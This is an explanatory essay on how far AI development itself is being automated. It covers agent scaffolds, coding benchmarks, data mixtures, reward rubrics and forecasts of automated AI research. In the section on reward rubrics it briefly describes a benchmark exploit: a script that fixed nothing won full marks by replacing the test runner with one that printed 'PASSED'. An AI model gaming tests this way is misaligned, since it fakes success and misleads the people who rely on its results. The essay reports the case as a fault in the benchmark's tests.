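Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve already used a similar loop in 2025. A language model proposed changes to a program, an automatic test scored them, and the best versions became starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve made one operation used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened their training by about 1%. In June 2026 the company Recursive said that one system had set records on nanochat, on another fast-training contest and on tests of low-level chip code (CLS, 2026, *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal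 autoresearch system*).

People still choose the metric to improve, but they are also letting AI write some of the instructions. Garry's List quotes Karpathy as saying that AI wrote 90% of the file that guides his agent.

### Agent scaffolds

An agent's *scaffold* is the prompts, tools and control loop that people write around a model. Scaffolds for coding agents vary widely. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Aider gives the model no tools and lets the user direct the work, while SWE-agent offers 35 tools. Mini-SWE-agent shows the model the full history so far, whereas OpenHands condenses it.

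Simple scaffolds now do well on coding benchmarks. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that one of them, mini-SWE-agent, solved about 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), the model Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of 642 harder tasks with the same scaffold. GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, but because the models differ, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold.

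Vats and Golev's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared two models in three scaffolds on the same 50 tasks. For a given model, the share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but the tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. A better scaffold may therefore save a lot of money without helping the model solve many more tasks.

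It is less clear whether stronger models need less scaffolding. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), two models had to write a missing piece of a program. A scaffold with a limit of ten steps raised the smaller model's score from 5.9 to 24.5 but lowered the larger one's from 66.6 to 39.6. Inside the scaffold, the models had to find the relevant file themselves, which used up some of the steps. With a limit of 75 steps, the larger model scored 63.5.

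In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but found otherwise. GAIA tests models on general tasks such as finding facts online and reading files. On its harder questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model tested, varied by 28 percentage points across three scaffolds. The gap was 14 points when Starace counted attempts spoiled by a software fault as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

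AI agents can write scaffolds too. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), agents wrote scaffolds to help a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, reason about what other people believe. The best scaffold raised the model's score from 0.489 to 0.912, close to the 0.939 it reached with a scaffold based on human ideas. The gains depended mainly on which model wrote the scaffold and how long that model reasoned, and a stronger target model had less to gain.

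### Data mixtures

Developers also decide how much web text, code and other material to include in the training data. DoReMi, a method from 2023, trains a small model to find the proportions for a large one. A model with 8 billion weights trained on these proportions needed 2.6 times fewer steps to match the accuracy of one trained on the standard mixture. But the best mixture depends on what the model is for. More code may improve programming but leave less room for poetry, so someone has to decide how to score the result before a search can find the best mixture.

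### Why reward rubrics are different

A *reward rubric* is a list of criteria for scoring a model's answers during reinforcement learning. A rubric for medical questions might give five points for recommending a doctor when a fever lasts more than three days and subtract three for naming a drug without mentioning its risks. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

An optimiser can be learned because developers can judge it by a separate measure, whether it lowers the loss. A rubric defines what counts as good, so learning a better one requires a further standard to judge it by. Developers can avoid writing the criteria by training a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers, but they still have to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to handle disagreements between them. If doctors prefer cautious answers and patients prefer direct ones, the data contains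 both preferences but no rule for choosing between them.

Even in programming, where tests seem to give a clear standard, people often write faulty tests. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks in the original version of SWE-Bench Pro. Many tests required something that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution could fail. A script that fixed nothing, on the other hand, got full marks by replacing the program that ran the tests with one that printed "PASSED".

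AI helped find these faults, but people made the final decisions. In the last round of checks, AI audits flagged 200 tasks. Engineers checked each flag against the rule that a task's instructions must state any behaviour its tests check, and they left 45 tasks unchanged because the flags were wrong. An AI agent might apply that rule just as well, but someone would still have had to choose it.

### A ranking by the earlier signs

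The table shows whether each part has the four signs seen in earlier crossovers. It leaves out reward rubrics because a rubric is itself the measure. Only a plain "yes" counts towards the total.

| Part | Incumbent's gains shrinking | Learned part already inside | Rival improves with scale | Trusted measure | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training recipes | Unclear | Yes; agents write some of the code | Yes, on little evidence | Yes | 3 |
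| Agent scaffolds | In coding only | Yes; models write some prompts | Yes; better models write better scaffolds | Partly; benchmarks contain faults | 2 |
| Tokenisers | Unclear | Yes; data sets the vocabulary | Unclear | Yes | 2 |
| Update rules | Unclear | No | Yes; more games gave a better rule | In games only | 1 |
| Optimisers | No | No | Unclear | Yes | 1 |
| Data mixtures | Unclear | Yes; learned filters select web pages | Unclear | Partly | 1 |

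This forecast is weak, because the same signs ranked radiology ahead of Go. It also places optimisers near the bottom, even though learned ones have already matched Muon in small tests, because the signs don't include closeness to parity. AI will probably come to write the code for recipes and scaffolds, but that wouldn't strictly be a crossover.

The ranking would be wrong if a leading developer trained its main model with a learned optimiser, or without a tokeniser, while people still wrote most of the changes to its training recipe. Outsiders might not find out, because developers publish few details of how they train their best models.

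### Forecasts of automated AI research

If AI could do all the work of AI researchers, it could redesign every part in the table. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI would probably reach that level in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before this update, even the group member who expected the first milestone soonest gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

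Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on an index of benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

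That figure is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it from the published report.

Lifland and colleagues combine several methods, which mostly give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. The methods depend heavily on data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Their own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November. They concluded that the model was wrong, but such an unlikely result is also a reason to doubt the measurement. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, overestimated the pace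 of progress in its first year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the expected pace. They later revised that figure to 75%.

Tadepalli (2026) suggests in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the acceleration may instead come from faster growth in the compute used for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more experimental compute. In one model that Tadepalli cites, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

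Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes individual researchers as productive as they report. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. By Tadepalli's calculation, even a sevenfold speedup would mean that Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models. When OpenAI gave its own researchers a similar choice, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues, which Tadepalli calculates corresponds to a speedup of only about 1.3 times. But OpenAI asked about going back to GPT-5.2, so this estimate excludes any speedup that GPT-5.2 already provided.

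OpenAI's other figures show uneven progress. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal results with extrapolations from benchmarks. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time is 33 times the length OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times the length Google measured.

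Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between these views. He thinks the METR report is evidence that AI research will be fully automated sooner, but weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards. A shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress once AI does all the work.

OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which is later than the AI Futures Project's forecast. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model.
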